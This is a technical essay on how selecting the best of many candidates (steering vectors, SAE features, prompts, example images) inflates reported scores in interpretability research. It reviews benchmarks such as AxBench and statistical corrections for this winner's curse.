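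Some results in the post support this reading. Scores depended heavily on the prompt, and the third-place vector did very well on the first prompt but not on the last. Retesting the top vectors on new prompts would have shown how much of their lead was real.

Instead, the post's author added the top three vectors together, each at a third of its strength, and the sum outperformed all three. Averaging should keep what the vectors share and cancel some of what is unique to each. The test used the same prompts that had been used to select the three vectors. This probably inflated the best single vector's score at least as much as the sum's, so the improvement is more convincing than it may look.

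But the score measured only talk about weddings. When the prompt was a sentence calling science an antidote to superstition, the combined vector made the model write that it was not a wedding expert, or that people get excited about weddings. One commenter found these continuations monomaniacal. The author replied that obsession had been the aim, and that a useful test would have to consider what people want from a reply.

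### Fifty equally good vectors

If twenty vectors each have an independent 50% chance of success on each prompt, the best of them averages about 7.9 successes on ten prompts. With 50 such vectors, the best averages 8.4. This average comes from calculating how likely the best vector is to reach each score. For example, a given vector gets eight or more successes with probability 56/1,024, or about 5%, so all 50 get fewer than eight in 6% of searches.

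A researcher should therefore expect the best vector to show a success rate of about 84%, even though its true rate is 50%. In slightly more than half of such searches, two or more vectors tie for the highest observed rate.

Testing each vector on 100 prompts would bring the winner's average down to about 61%, but someone would have to grade 5,000 replies for all fifty vectors.

The search can still be worth running when some vectors are better than others. If five of the 50 succeed 80% of the time and the rest 50%, testing each vector on ten prompts will pick one of those five in about five searches out of six. The winner succeeds on an average of 94% of its test prompts, but its true success rate averages 75%. The researcher has probably found a good vector, but its test score is a poor estimate of its true success rate.

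### Selections that stack up

Researchers usually choose a layer and strength as well as a vector. If they try each of the 50 vectors at four layers and 14 strengths, they have 2,800 combinations to choose from. If each combination has a 50% chance of success on each prompt and the results are independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one combination succeeds on all ten prompts, and on average nearly three do. Those combinations tie at the maximum score, so the score can't distinguish them. In practice, a vector produces similar replies at strengths 10 and 12, so the results aren't independent and the effect is that of choosing from a smaller pool.

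*Look Before You Steer* (2026) selects SAE features in stages. It ranks them by how much more often they are active on task prompts than on neutral prompts, and keeps the top 300. It then discards features that hardly change the model's output, and tries the rest at eight strengths from 0.25 to 20. In one layer of the larger Gemma model, 2.7% of features still hadn't responded at the highest strength, compared with 46% in a deeper layer. The paper reports these percentages beside its averages. An average over the responsive features alone would make the deeper layer look much easier to steer than it is.

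The choice of layer can also rest on small differences in score. For one behaviour of Qwen2.5-3B, *SteeringSafety* (2025) lists the layer at which each of five steering methods did best. These layers range from 11 to 25, but the best scores range only from 0.835 to 0.864. The choices weren't necessarily arbitrary, since different methods may work best at different layers, but it would be rash to conclude from one method's best layer that the concept is located there.

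The last selection happens when someone picks which replies to show. If a vector works on only 10% of prompts, 20 replies to different prompts will include at least one success 88% of the time, and readers can't tell from a single striking example whether it was the only reply generated or one of 20. Steering can also push some replies away from the intended behaviour, and showing only successes would hide these cases. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures the share of samples in which this happens.

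### How AxBench keeps score

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, built the benchmark that most later work on steering towards a concept uses. It takes 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE features and asks each method to make a Gemma 2 model work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A second language model rates each reply 0, 1 or 2 on three questions:

- Does the reply contain the concept?
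- Does it address the instruction?
- Is it fluent?

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings,

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

and it is 0 if any rating is 0. A monomaniacal reply about weddings would get 2 for the concept and perhaps 0 for the instruction, so it would score nothing.

Every concept has ten instructions, and the steered model answers each at 14 strengths. Wu and colleagues split the instructions in half. They choose the strength with the best average on one half and report its score on the other. This removes the part of the winner's curse that comes from luck on the five instructions used for the choice. The table gives averages over two layers in each of two models. Detection is the chance that a method ranks a text that contains the concept above one that doesn't.

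| Method | Detection | Steering score (0–2) | Win rate against SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| ReFT-r1 (trained vector) | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE feature, by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 | 50.0% |
| SAE feature, chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |

With three levels per question, a reply's overall score can only be 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Since every score above 0 is at least 1, an average of 0.165 means that at most 16.5% of the replies steered by SAE features scored above 0. If a feature's successes on different instructions are independent, at least 40% of the features must have scored 0 on all five test instructions.

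The many zeros produce many ties. When a feature scores 0 at all 14 strengths on the first five instructions, the tie-breaking rule determines which strength is used. If the program goes through the strengths in ascending order and keeps the first maximum, it will select the weakest. Ties also affect the win rates, because Wu and colleagues count a tie as half a win. A win rate of 48.8% can come from two methods that beat each other about equally often, or from two that mostly tie because they fail on the same concepts.

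The ratings are also noisy. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports a check in which five people rated 30 steered replies each. The correlation between people was 0.57, and the correlation between the judging model and the people was 0.58. The paper reasonably takes this as support for the automatic judge, since it agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another. But a correlation of 0.58 means the judge's ratings and a person's share only about a third of their variance, so with five replies per strength, one strength could easily score highest by luck.

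### The price of an oracle

A less careful evaluation would choose the strength using all ten instructions and report its score on the same ten. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, call this an oracle score, because nobody using the vector on new instructions could know in advance which strength would work best. They call the score from splitting the instructions into two halves a fair score, and don't mention a winner's curse. Because they report both scores for the same vectors, the difference measures the bias unusually directly.

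The paper compares full-sequence steering vectors (FSSVs), which act on every token of the prompt and reply, with prompt-only steering vectors (PrOSVs), which act on just four prompt tokens. An FSSV needs a separately chosen strength for each concept. A PrOSV learns its strength during training, so there is no later choice of strength and no oracle score to report. Plain training makes replies that contain the concept more probable, and preference training also contrasts them with replies that don't.

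| Model and training | FSSV, fair | FSSV, oracle | Gap | PrOSV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, preference | 0.877 | 1.022 | 0.145 | 0.905 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, plain | 0.798 | 0.952 | 0.154 | 1.049 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, preference | 0.947 | 1.138 | 0.191 | 1.102 |

The oracle raises the scores by 17% to 20%. In two of the three rows, this reverses the ranking, so a reader who saw only the oracle scores would conclude that the full-sequence vectors were better. In the last row, the oracle score also exceeds the 1.060 that the same model scored when prompted for the concept, while the fair score is well below it.

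The gap between the two scores only approximates the winner's curse, because the strength is chosen on ten instructions for the oracle score and on five for the other. A strength chosen on five instructions will be slightly worse, on average, than one chosen on ten. This widens the gap, which therefore overstates how much the oracle score is inflated. But the gap understates the inflation for anyone who chooses a strength on five instructions and reports the result on the same five, because the best average over five replies tends to be higher than the best average over ten.

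The fair score depends on how the instructions are divided. Bao and colleagues repeated the Gemma experiment with ten random divisions, and the score ranged from 0.831 to 0.906, even though each figure is an average over 500 concepts. The most favourable division would have put the full-sequence vectors level with PrOSV's 0.905. Reporting only the best of several divisions would therefore reintroduce the winner's curse that the fair score is meant to remove. Bao and colleagues report the average of the ten, 0.877.

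Testing on fresh instructions also can't correct a consistent bias in the judge. Bao and colleagues note that the judging model tends to favour longer replies. A steering strength that makes replies long-winded could therefore score best on the first half of the instructions and keep its advantage on the second.

Some papers use one fixed setting for every concept. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) does this and argues that picking the best strength for each concept can hide how sensitive a method is to strength. This complaint is fair even when the scores come from held-out instructions, because a vector that works at only one of 14 strengths can get the same score as one that works at ten. The second vector is better evidence that the direction represents the concept.

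*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports the strength with the best average over all concepts. That average varies much less than five replies do, so taking the highest of a few should inflate it only slightly. The paper also tested a minimum standard for fluency and following the instruction. This introduced another kind of selection, because only concepts on which every method met the standard stayed in the comparison. Raising the standard from 1.4 to 1.5 increased the apparent gain from steering with one older method from 96% to 119%, because it removed concepts that method handled badly. For this reason, the paper leaves the standard out of its main results.

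### Choosing features by what they do

The poor results for SAE features in AxBench may be due as much to how the features were chosen as to SAEs themselves. Choosing the feature that best detects a concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse, so a feature that detects a concept well does not necessarily steer well.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) explain this by distinguishing input features, which respond to patterns in the text, from output features, which change what the model writes next. To tell them apart, they first project the feature's direction directly onto the model's vocabulary and list the 20 highest-scoring tokens. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that appear on this list.

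The output score comes from an intervention:

1. Give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,".
2. Amplify the feature strongly and record the probabilities for the next token.
3. Find the listed token that now ranks highest, and multiply its probability p by 1 − r/V, where r is its rank and V is the size of the vocabulary.
4. Subtract the same quantity for the model without the intervention.

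A feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Steering with it had no clear effect at moderate strengths, and at a high strength the model kept repeating "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Someone who labelled the feature from the steered text alone might have called it "school". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

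Few features had high values for both scores, so steering is a limited check on labels drawn from top-ranked text. A label may correctly describe what a feature detects even if steering with that feature fails to produce the labelled concept.

Arad and colleagues then kept only features with high output scores. In a test that counted listed tokens in the steered text, the average rose from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4 under the strictest filter. Randomly removing as many features made no significant difference. This test partly repeats the selection because the output score depends on the same list of tokens. The AxBench results are better evidence because a separate model rated whole replies.

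| SAE features included (Gemma 2 9B) | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as measured by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, as measured by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain, which is about right relative to the scores of Wu and colleagues. Relative to Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered scores, filtering multiplied the result by 1.9 in layer 20 and by 1.2 in layer 31. Three quarters of the improvement over Wu and colleagues in layer 31 appeared before any filtering. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may be responsible. Either would show how much these scores can change for reasons unrelated to the features.

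The filtered averages also cover only the features that passed, whereas the score for prompting covers every concept. The higher average therefore doesn't help a user who wants to steer towards a concept whose feature failed the filter. The comparison supports the claim that some SAE features steer well and can be found with little compute, but not the claim that SAEs now do nearly as well as other methods on any given concept.

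Even so, the filter differs from a longer search because it adds new information. A longer search tries more candidates with the same noisy score, so much of the increase in the top score comes from luck. The filter's output score uses a different prompt and needs neither a judge nor the test instructions, so a feature can't pass the filter by being lucky on the test.

If scores are normally distributed and real differences between vectors account for a quarter of their variance, the top-scoring vector of 50 is truly 1.12 standard deviations better than average. Doubling the search to 100 vectors raises this to 1.25. A scoring rule that doubled the share of real differences to one half would raise it to 1.59 with the original 50, and matching that with the old rule would take about 800 vectors. The winner's score would also be less inflated under the better rule, since half of its lead would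 remain on fresh prompts instead of a quarter.

Jørgensen and Hansen combined the output score with better labels. They looked for SAE features whose activity on Stack Exchange posts matched the tags that users of the question-and-answer site had given their own posts. After removing features with very low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches and tried each at 20 strengths on 20 instructions. They repeatedly chose the strength using three quarters of the instructions and scored it on the rest. The features steered nearly as well as LoRA, a common way of retraining a model with little compute, but not as well as prompting.

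They also tried to limit selection bias in the method itself by tuning it on layer 32 and seven of the site's forums, and keeping layer 17 and four other forums for the final test. Since the 50 features are the best matches from a large pool, the result shows what well-chosen features can do but is little evidence of what a typical feature can do.

### The same bias in prompts

Someone who writes 100 prompts, tests them all and reports the best score faces the same selection bias as someone who tests 100 steering vectors. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026), one of the few papers in this area to use the term "winner's curse", measured this bias. It recorded which test items each prompt got right, then used these records to simulate repeated searches. The searches covered three classification tasks and two small models, with 1 to 100 candidate prompts and 20 to 200 test items.

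The inflation grew with the number of prompts and was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test items. On Subj, a task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones, the best of 100 prompts scored 0.088 above its true accuracy on 100 test items, so a prompt with a true accuracy of 80% would have scored nearly 89%.

If 100 independent prompts were each right half the time, the expected inflation would be about 0.125. Real prompts overlap a great deal, and the paper estimates that its pools of 105 to 111 prompts behaved like only 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones. Relative to their number, prompts written by a language model were much less varied than those written by hand or made by altering existing prompts. This matters for steering because the wedding vectors also came from phrases written by a language model.

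The estimated effective number of candidates can't simply replace N in the formula for a maximum. Accuracy on 100 items has a standard error of at most 0.05, so the best of three or four independent prompts would be inflated by only about 0.05, well short of 0.088. Overlap between prompts should also reduce the inflation, because near-copies provide fewer independent chances of a lucky score, but the paper presents overlap as making the problem worse than in the textbook case. The measured inflation is easier to interpret than the effective number of candidates.

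An option chosen for its inflated score can still be nearly as good as the best one. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) used estimates from part of the test data to look for the best of 60 ways of setting up an AI agent. With 20% of the data, the setup with the highest estimate was really the 12th best, with a true score of 51.3% against 54.7% for the best. With 7%, the estimated and true rankings were almost unrelated, and the setup with the highest estimate was the 10th best, at 46.4% against 47.8%. But a researcher who treated either setup as the explanation for why some agents do well would have been studying the wrong one.

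A researcher who can grade only a fixed number of replies has to choose between testing more candidates and using more test items for each. For prompts, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* found that the better choice depended on the task. It was best to use almost the whole grading budget on test items when accuracy was already near its ceiling, but trying more prompts continued to help when there was still room for improvement.

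## Ways to correct for the selection

The simplest remedy is to choose the winner on one set of data and test it on another, as Wu and colleagues did when they picked each steering strength on five instructions and scored it on five more. When the score is noisy, testing on fresh data removes the part of the winner's lead that came from luck.

A unit's activation has no noise, so researchers need to test the description of the unit. For the unit whose strongest response was to a photograph of a lighthouse, a researcher could look at the top photographs in one half of the 50,000 and write a label, such as "red and white stripes". Someone who can't see the activations then picks photographs with and without these stripes from the other half. If the label is right, the striped photographs should activate the unit more strongly.

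If scores are normally distributed, setting aside half of a pool of 50,000 photographs lowers the average maximum only from 4.24 to 4.08 standard deviations above the mean. Setting measurements aside does more harm, because a steering vector tested on half as many prompts gets a score with 41% more noise, and the search is then more likely to pick a poor vector.

*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured this kind of trade-off by dividing 15 variants of its data between selecting SAE features and evaluating the selection. Reliability, meaning the agreement between random halves of the data, was highest at 0.80 with five variants for selection and fell to 0.68 with ten. Larger selection sets made the choice of features more consistent but left fewer variants for evaluation. The overlap between features chosen in different splits rose from 0.39 with three selection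 variants to 0.65 with ten.

A winner can pass a held-out test that it should have failed. Bastani and colleagues construct a model that predicts past data accurately but is consistently wrong about one very rare option. The option is too rare to raise the model's average error much on ordinary data, but a search for the best predicted outcome selects it. A good average on held-out photographs is therefore weak evidence about inputs as unusual as the winner.

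The test data also need to differ from the original data in the right way. *Position* (2026), a paper on studying models through their training, argues that an explanation should still predict a model's behaviour when the supposed mechanism is present but competing shortcuts no longer work. For the feature labelled "bird on a branch" from its top photographs, bare branches and a gull over open sea would test the label much better than more birds on branches.

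### Comparing two halves of the pool

In a split-half check, a researcher divides the pool at random, finds the top-scoring photograph in each half and compares the two. The photographs will differ, but they can suggest the same concept. To avoid relying on impressions, the researcher can write a label from each half and use it to predict activations in the other. If glare put the lighthouse first in one half, the winner in the other half will probably have a different peculiarity.

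When both halves of the data score the same candidates, researchers can compare the two rankings directly. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) does this for lists of the input variables that matter most to a model. One of its measures is Jaccard similarity, the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two top-ten lists with five items in common have a similarity of 5/15, or 0.33.

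A correlation between halves understates the reliability of the full data, because each half is noisier than the whole. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this. If r is the correlation between halves, the reliability of the whole is

ρ = 2r / (1 + r).

The formula holds because r is the share of the variance in a half that comes from lasting differences. Doubling the data halves the variance from noise, so the share becomes r / (r + (1 − r)/2). *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) used this correction when measuring how irrelevant context changed language models' accuracy on each question. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions, the average correlation between halves was 0.73, which corresponds to 0.84 for the full data.

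A longer version of the formula gives the number of repetitions needed. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, the detection scores had correlations between draws of only 0.18 on the smaller model and 0.07 on the larger. To reach 0.75, which the paper counts as good, a researcher would have to average about 14 draws on the smaller model and 40 on the larger. Each draw has to use different passages, because the correlations were a misleadingly high 0.82 and 0.93 when the paper kept the passages fixed and only reworded the descriptions.

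A split-half check can detect patterns that arose by chance, but not those caused by a context that both halves share. If 90% of the photographs of branches include a bird, there is a 35% chance that the top five in both halves will all include one, and the agreement would make the wrong label look better supported. BERT's misleading neurons would probably pass the check too, because two random halves of the Quora questions come from the same region of BERT's representation space. Dividing the pool by source, with Wikipedia in one half and novels in the other, is a stricter test.

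### Correcting the winner's score

Statisticians can also correct a winner's score without setting data aside. The simplest correction is shrinkage, which moves every score towards the average. If a share h of the variance comes from real differences between candidates, the corrected score is

average + h × (score − average).

The split-half reliability of the full data is an estimate of h.

In the earlier example of 50 steering vectors, where five succeed 80% of the time and the rest 50%, the winner scores 94% on average on its ten test prompts, but its true rate averages 75%. The true rates of all 50 average 53%, and real differences between vectors account for about a quarter of the variance in the scores, so shrinkage gives 0.53 + 0.25 × (0.94 − 0.53), or about 63%. This is closer to the true rate than 94% is, but it is too low because the formula suits normally distributed differences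 and these vectors fall into two groups. A calculation that allowed for the two groups would give 73% for a vector with nine successes and 78% for one with ten. Empirical Bayes methods try to estimate the distribution of true rates from the scores.

Other methods give a range for the winner's true value. An ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of a score, which is too narrow for a score picked because it was the highest. A safe but crude solution is to extend the intervals for all 50 vectors to 3.29 standard errors, so that there is a 95% chance that every interval contains its vector's true value, and then use the winner's interval.

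Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, describe a narrower interval called the zoom correction. It hardly allows for candidates far below the top, because they had almost no chance of winning. If five of the 50 vectors are close together at the top and the rest are far behind, the interval extends about 2.6 standard errors. If one vector is far ahead of the rest, it returns to 1.96. The method needs a known limit on how likely errors of each size are, but the errors don't have to be independent, which is useful when many candidates are near-copies of one another.

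The zoom correction's guarantee is an average over all the candidates that might have won. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method aimed at a guarantee for the particular winner. For example, in 95% of the experiments that vector 17 wins, the interval should contain vector 17's true value. In the paper's simulation, the zoom correction didn't meet this stricter standard. An older method did, but its intervals were about six times as long as the new method's.

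Bakshi and colleagues get shorter intervals by choosing the winner partly at random. They choose a candidate with score s with probability proportional to exp(s/(τσ)), where σ is the spread of the scores and τ sets the amount of randomness. Because they know these probabilities exactly, they can calculate how the choice distorts the winning score. With 50 candidates, τ = 0.025 keeps the average loss in score below a tenth of a standard deviation.

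*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) shows that the best correction depends on its purpose. Suppose the winning vector scores 90%, its true rate is 70%, and the best vector's true rate is 75%. The score overestimates the winner by 20 points and the best vector by 15. The 5-point difference is the regret, the loss from choosing the wrong vector. Cross-fitting divides the data and uses each part in turn for choosing and for testing. In simulated experiments with two treatments, it had the least bias when the treatments were equally good. When they differed a lot, the uncorrected score had the least bias, and it was also the best guide to which treatment to pick.

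None of these corrections provides a better example. Shrinkage moves every score by the same rule, so the same input still scores highest. The lighthouse's score of 14.2 was already correct. A researcher can use shrinkage to predict that another striped photograph will score lower, but shrinkage doesn't remove the glare and the bare sky from the lighthouse photograph.

One statistical method changes what researchers report, though it applies to the choice of features, not examples. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the SAE features that have the same statistical pattern but no connection of their own to the task. A feature counts as a discovery only if it does sufficiently better than its copy. The paper reports 129 discoveries and says that at most 10% are false. That limit applies to the average over many repetitions, so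 a single list could have a higher share of false discoveries. A feature that passes can still have a misleading label.

### Showing more than the winner

Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025) recognise in *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* that a feature's top example may not be typical of what activates it. To address this, they labelled each SAE feature they studied in MusicGen, a model that generates music, from its ten highest-scoring clips instead of one. This makes it easier to ignore a peculiarity of a single recording.

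The top ten are still extremes, and how extreme they are depends on how common the feature is. Singh and colleagues kept features that were active in 1% to 25% of clips. In a set of 10,000 clips, the top ten would be the top 10% of the 100 clips that activate the rarest of these features, but the top 0.4% of the 2,500 that activate the most common. Ranking by activation also doesn't favour common kinds of music, although the top ten are meant to approximate the most common kind that activates the feature. Singh and colleagues used the same ten clips to judge steering, by measuring how closely the steered music resembled them.

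Taking examples from several activation levels addresses narrow labels more directly, and it modestly improved two of the three scores that Paulo and colleagues used for language-model features. Its main drawback is the time people need to review the examples. Singh and colleagues calculate that playing ten 10-second clips for each of 655 features would take 18 hours, so playing ten clips from each of five levels would take 91 hours.

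The result also depends on how a researcher defines the levels. If each level contains the same number of inputs, most levels will consist of weak activations, whereas levels that span equal ranges of activation give more weight to the rare strong ones. Neither choice helps if the same bird appears at every level.

### Sampling in proportion to the score

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* treats an explanation as a whole distribution of images. Let p(x) be the probability of image x in ordinary data and s(x) the feature's activation. The goal is a distribution q whose average activation is at least m but which otherwise stays as close to p as possible. The paper measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

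KL(q‖p) = the average over q of ln(q(x)/p(x)),

which is 0 when the two distributions are the same and grows as q favours images that are rare under p. The solution is the tilted distribution,

q_β(x) = p(x) e^(βs(x)) / Z,

where β sets how strongly it favours high activations. Z is the average of e^(βs(x)) over ordinary images, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0, the distribution is just that of ordinary images.

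The proof is short. Choose β so that the average activation under q_β is exactly m. Since ln(q_β/p) = βs − ln Z, the divergence of q_β from p is βm − ln Z. For any other distribution q,

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q_β) + β × (average of s over q) − ln Z.

A KL divergence is never negative, and the average of s over q is at least m, so the total is at least βm − ln Z. No other distribution with the required average activation is closer to ordinary images.

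If activations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, tilting raises their average by β and leaves their spread unchanged. With β = 2, the average activation is 2 standard deviations above the original mean, compared with 4.2 for the top photograph of 50,000.

Tilting makes images less extreme, but it doesn't separate the concept from idiosyncrasy. If the concept accounts for a quarter of the variance, images with an average score of 2 are on average 1 standard deviation above the mean on the concept and 1.7 above it on idiosyncrasy, the same ratio as for a maximum. The advantage of tilting is that a viewer sees many images with different peculiarities, at a level that ordinary images reach. Heavy tails are also a problem here because they make Z infinite, so the tilted distribution doesn't exist.

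### Why thresholds and finite pools fall short

An alternative is to set a threshold and draw images at random from those above it. If activations are normally distributed, a threshold of about 1.57 gives the same average activation as the tilted distribution, 2. Two thirds of the images drawn this way lie within half a standard deviation of the threshold, because higher activations are rarer. In the tilted distribution, 29% of the images above 1.57 lie that close to it. Thresholding also changes the data distribution more, with a KL divergence of 2.85 instead of 2.

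The distributional paper compared the two approaches on points in a plane, grouped in four clusters, with a score that depends on direction. The table shows three results for each target average. The first, distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the new and original distributions give to any set of points. The second is the share of points above the threshold that exceed it by less than 0.05. The third is how far the distribution moves when the target average rises by 0.08.

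| Average score | Method | Distance from ordinary data | Share just above threshold | Change after a small shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Threshold | 0.203 | 1.03% | 0.017 |
| 5 | Tilted | 0.150 | 1.01% | 0.013 |
| 6 | Threshold | 0.418 | 1.40% | 0.032 |
| 6 | Tilted | 0.314 | 1.04% | 0.015 |
| 7 | Threshold | 0.620 | 1.86% | 0.035 |
| 7 | Tilted | 0.510 | 0.83% | 0.019 |

Tilting did better throughout, though at an average of 5 the shares just above the threshold were nearly equal. The threshold's greater sensitivity matters because a slightly different cut-off can bring in different examples and suggest a different meaning.

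Applying the tilt to a fixed set of photographs has the opposite fault, since it can favour the most extreme ones. A photograph with score s is chosen with probability e^(βs) divided by the sum of e^(βs) over the pool. If three photographs score 14.2, 14.0 and 13.5, their probabilities are 43%, 35% and 21% with β = 1, but 88%, 12% and 0.1% with β = 10. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring photograph, or equally on those tied for first, so sampling again amounts to picking a top scorer. The distributional paper calls this winner-takes-most behaviour. Avoiding it at high activations requires a much larger supply of images, which a generator can provide.

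### Sampled images of visual features

EnergyDPS, the distributional paper's sampling method, uses a diffusion model to turn noise into a picture. At each step, the program estimates the finished picture and computes the gradient of the feature's activation on that estimate. It then changes the unfinished picture slightly in the direction that raises the activation. The resulting pictures are only approximately samples from the tilted distribution, for two reasons. Exact sampling would need a correction that can't be computed in practice, so the program uses this gradient instead. The program also stops making these changes once the activation passes a cap.

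The paper tested EnergyDPS on the image network DINOv3, using 100 features from a model closely related to an SAE. It compared EnergyDPS with MACO, which optimises the image directly, and with DiffExplainer, which optimises the numerical form of a prompt for Stable Diffusion. Four people and two AI models looked at sets of four images without knowing which method had produced them. They described what the images in each set had in common and rated its clarity from 1 to 4.

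| Method | Average activation | Human rating | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Seconds per image | Memory (GiB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 | 48 | 7.6 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 | 217 | 25.9 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.2 | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 | 96 | 14.2 |

All six raters ranked EnergyDPS first, and their descriptions of its images were slightly more alike than those for the other methods. The size of its lead is less certain. One person gave EnergyDPS 2.90 and MACO 2.77, while another gave them 3.57 and 1.02. The four people's individual scores average 2.88 for EnergyDPS, 2.02 for MACO and 1.79 for DiffExplainer. These averages don't quite match the summary figures in the table.

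The ratings show that the images are clear, but they don't establish that the images explain the features correctly, because nobody had to predict a feature's activation on a new image. In the BERT study, even random directions produced convincing patterns. A smaller test makes it less likely that the generator makes everything look meaningful, since GPT-5.4 gave EnergyDPS images an average rating of 2.90 for SAE features and 2.24 for single neurons.

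The comparison also left out the two most interesting alternatives, ordinary top photographs and images that activate a feature to a typical degree. Ordinary top photographs had beaten optimised images in earlier human studies. The paper set the target activation to match each feature's top four photographs, so the EnergyDPS images were about as extreme as those photographs. The study therefore tested whether extreme images could look natural, but didn't test whether typical images explain a feature better.

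One feature illustrates the benefit of sampling at several activation levels. Images with lower activations mostly showed green surfaces and lines, like a tennis court, while those with higher activations showed a tennis ball in more varied surroundings. Someone who saw only the top-scoring images would have labelled the feature "tennis ball" and missed its response to court-like scenes.

EnergyDPS takes twice as long per image as MACO. The paper reports that searching ImageNet takes 4,252 seconds, but this comparison favors EnergyDPS because one search can rank the photographs for every feature. EnergyDPS takes longer than the search for a researcher explaining more than 11 features with four images each.

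The images also depend on what the diffusion model has learned. In the paper, using a model trained only on faces lowered one automatic measure of image quality from 0.579 to 0.479 and barely changed another. Neither measures whether the images misrepresent the feature. A face model is unlikely to produce images that explain a feature for tennis courts, and even a general model may miss unnatural patterns that the network responds to.

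An earlier method avoids the need for a pretrained generator. Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2018), in *Diagnostic Visualization for Deep Neural Networks Using Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, add random noise to each step of ordinary activation maximisation. In the long run, the program visits images with probability proportional to

exp((s(x) + λR(x)) / T),

where R(x) rewards natural-looking images and T, the temperature, sets the amount of randomness. A low T brings the method close to maximising. In one run on small photographs, it produced a variety of boats instead of a single best boat.

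Sampling solves the grey-square problem in its simplest form. That unit's score was −r²/2, where r is the distance from plain grey, so sampling with T = 1 and no penalty produces exactly the static that excites it in ordinary data. Jiang and colleagues also average many samples to get a cleaner picture, but for this unit the average would again be a grey square.

### Texts with a similar activation

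*InverseScope* (Luo, Zhou and Dong, 2025) starts from the activations that an ordinary text produces in a language model and samples other texts that produce similar ones. Texts whose activations are closer to the original's are more likely to be sampled. If the original text is "John is a doctor", the sample might include "Mary is a doctor" but not "John hates apples". This would suggest that the activations encode the person's job but not the name.

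Luo and colleagues then test the suggestion with a feature consistency rate. They write a function that labels each text, here with the job it mentions, and measure how often sampled texts have the same label as their starting text. Because they average over many starting texts, the result doesn't depend on one striking example. The rate needs a baseline, because unrelated texts will agree half the time if only two jobs occur and are equally common.

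Random texts almost never come close to a target in a space with thousands of dimensions, so Luo and colleagues train a small language model to write texts that do. They train it separately for each task, on a narrow family of texts. This makes the method practical for models with up to 8 billion parameters, but it can't find a meaning outside that family.

### Searching less hard, or choosing the consensus

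Other methods limit the search itself. They were designed to choose among a language model's replies, so their results apply to explaining units only by analogy.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, apply the term "winner's curse" to best-of-n sampling. They prove that, under conditions that it meets, average true quality has at most one turning point as n grows. Suppose a reply at percentile u of the score has a true quality of u − u¹⁹, which rises until about the 85th percentile and falls to zero at the very top. The best of n then has an average quality of

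n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 19).

This is 0.45 for one reply, peaks at 0.63 for four and falls to 0.15 for a hundred.

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the turning point from a sample of replies whose scores and true quality are both known. It can also tune a softer selection method that uses the same exponential weights as tilting. In a simulation where the score was wrong only for the top 5% of 60,000 replies, the softer method achieved about 10% higher true quality than best-of-n with 50 or more candidates. When the score was always at odds with true quality, the best setting was not to select.

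Researchers could find the activation percentile at which examples are most useful to people. They would measure how well people predict the behavior of a sample of units from examples at different percentiles, then assume that other units are similar. The study would be expensive, but it would let researchers choose examples based on measurements instead of habit.

Pessimistic selection keeps the search but lowers the scores of unusual candidates. Yu and colleagues did this by subtracting a network's prediction error from the reward model's score. This worked best when the network learned to predict the reward model's own internal features. With 512 answers to school mathematics problems, the best accuracy was 81.0%, compared with 74.9% when the network predicted the features of a random network. On reasoning problems unlike the school mathematics the network had learned from, accuracy still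 fell from a peak of 18.5% to 11.0%, even when the penalty was combined with the reward model's score.

For the lighthouse unit, such a penalty might rank an ordinary striped awning above the tower in its glare. If the penalty were too large, the top-scoring photograph would be the most ordinary one in the pool, regardless of what the unit responds to. Wang and Shen's similarity term for graphs follows the same idea, but their top-scoring molecule still had five nitro groups.

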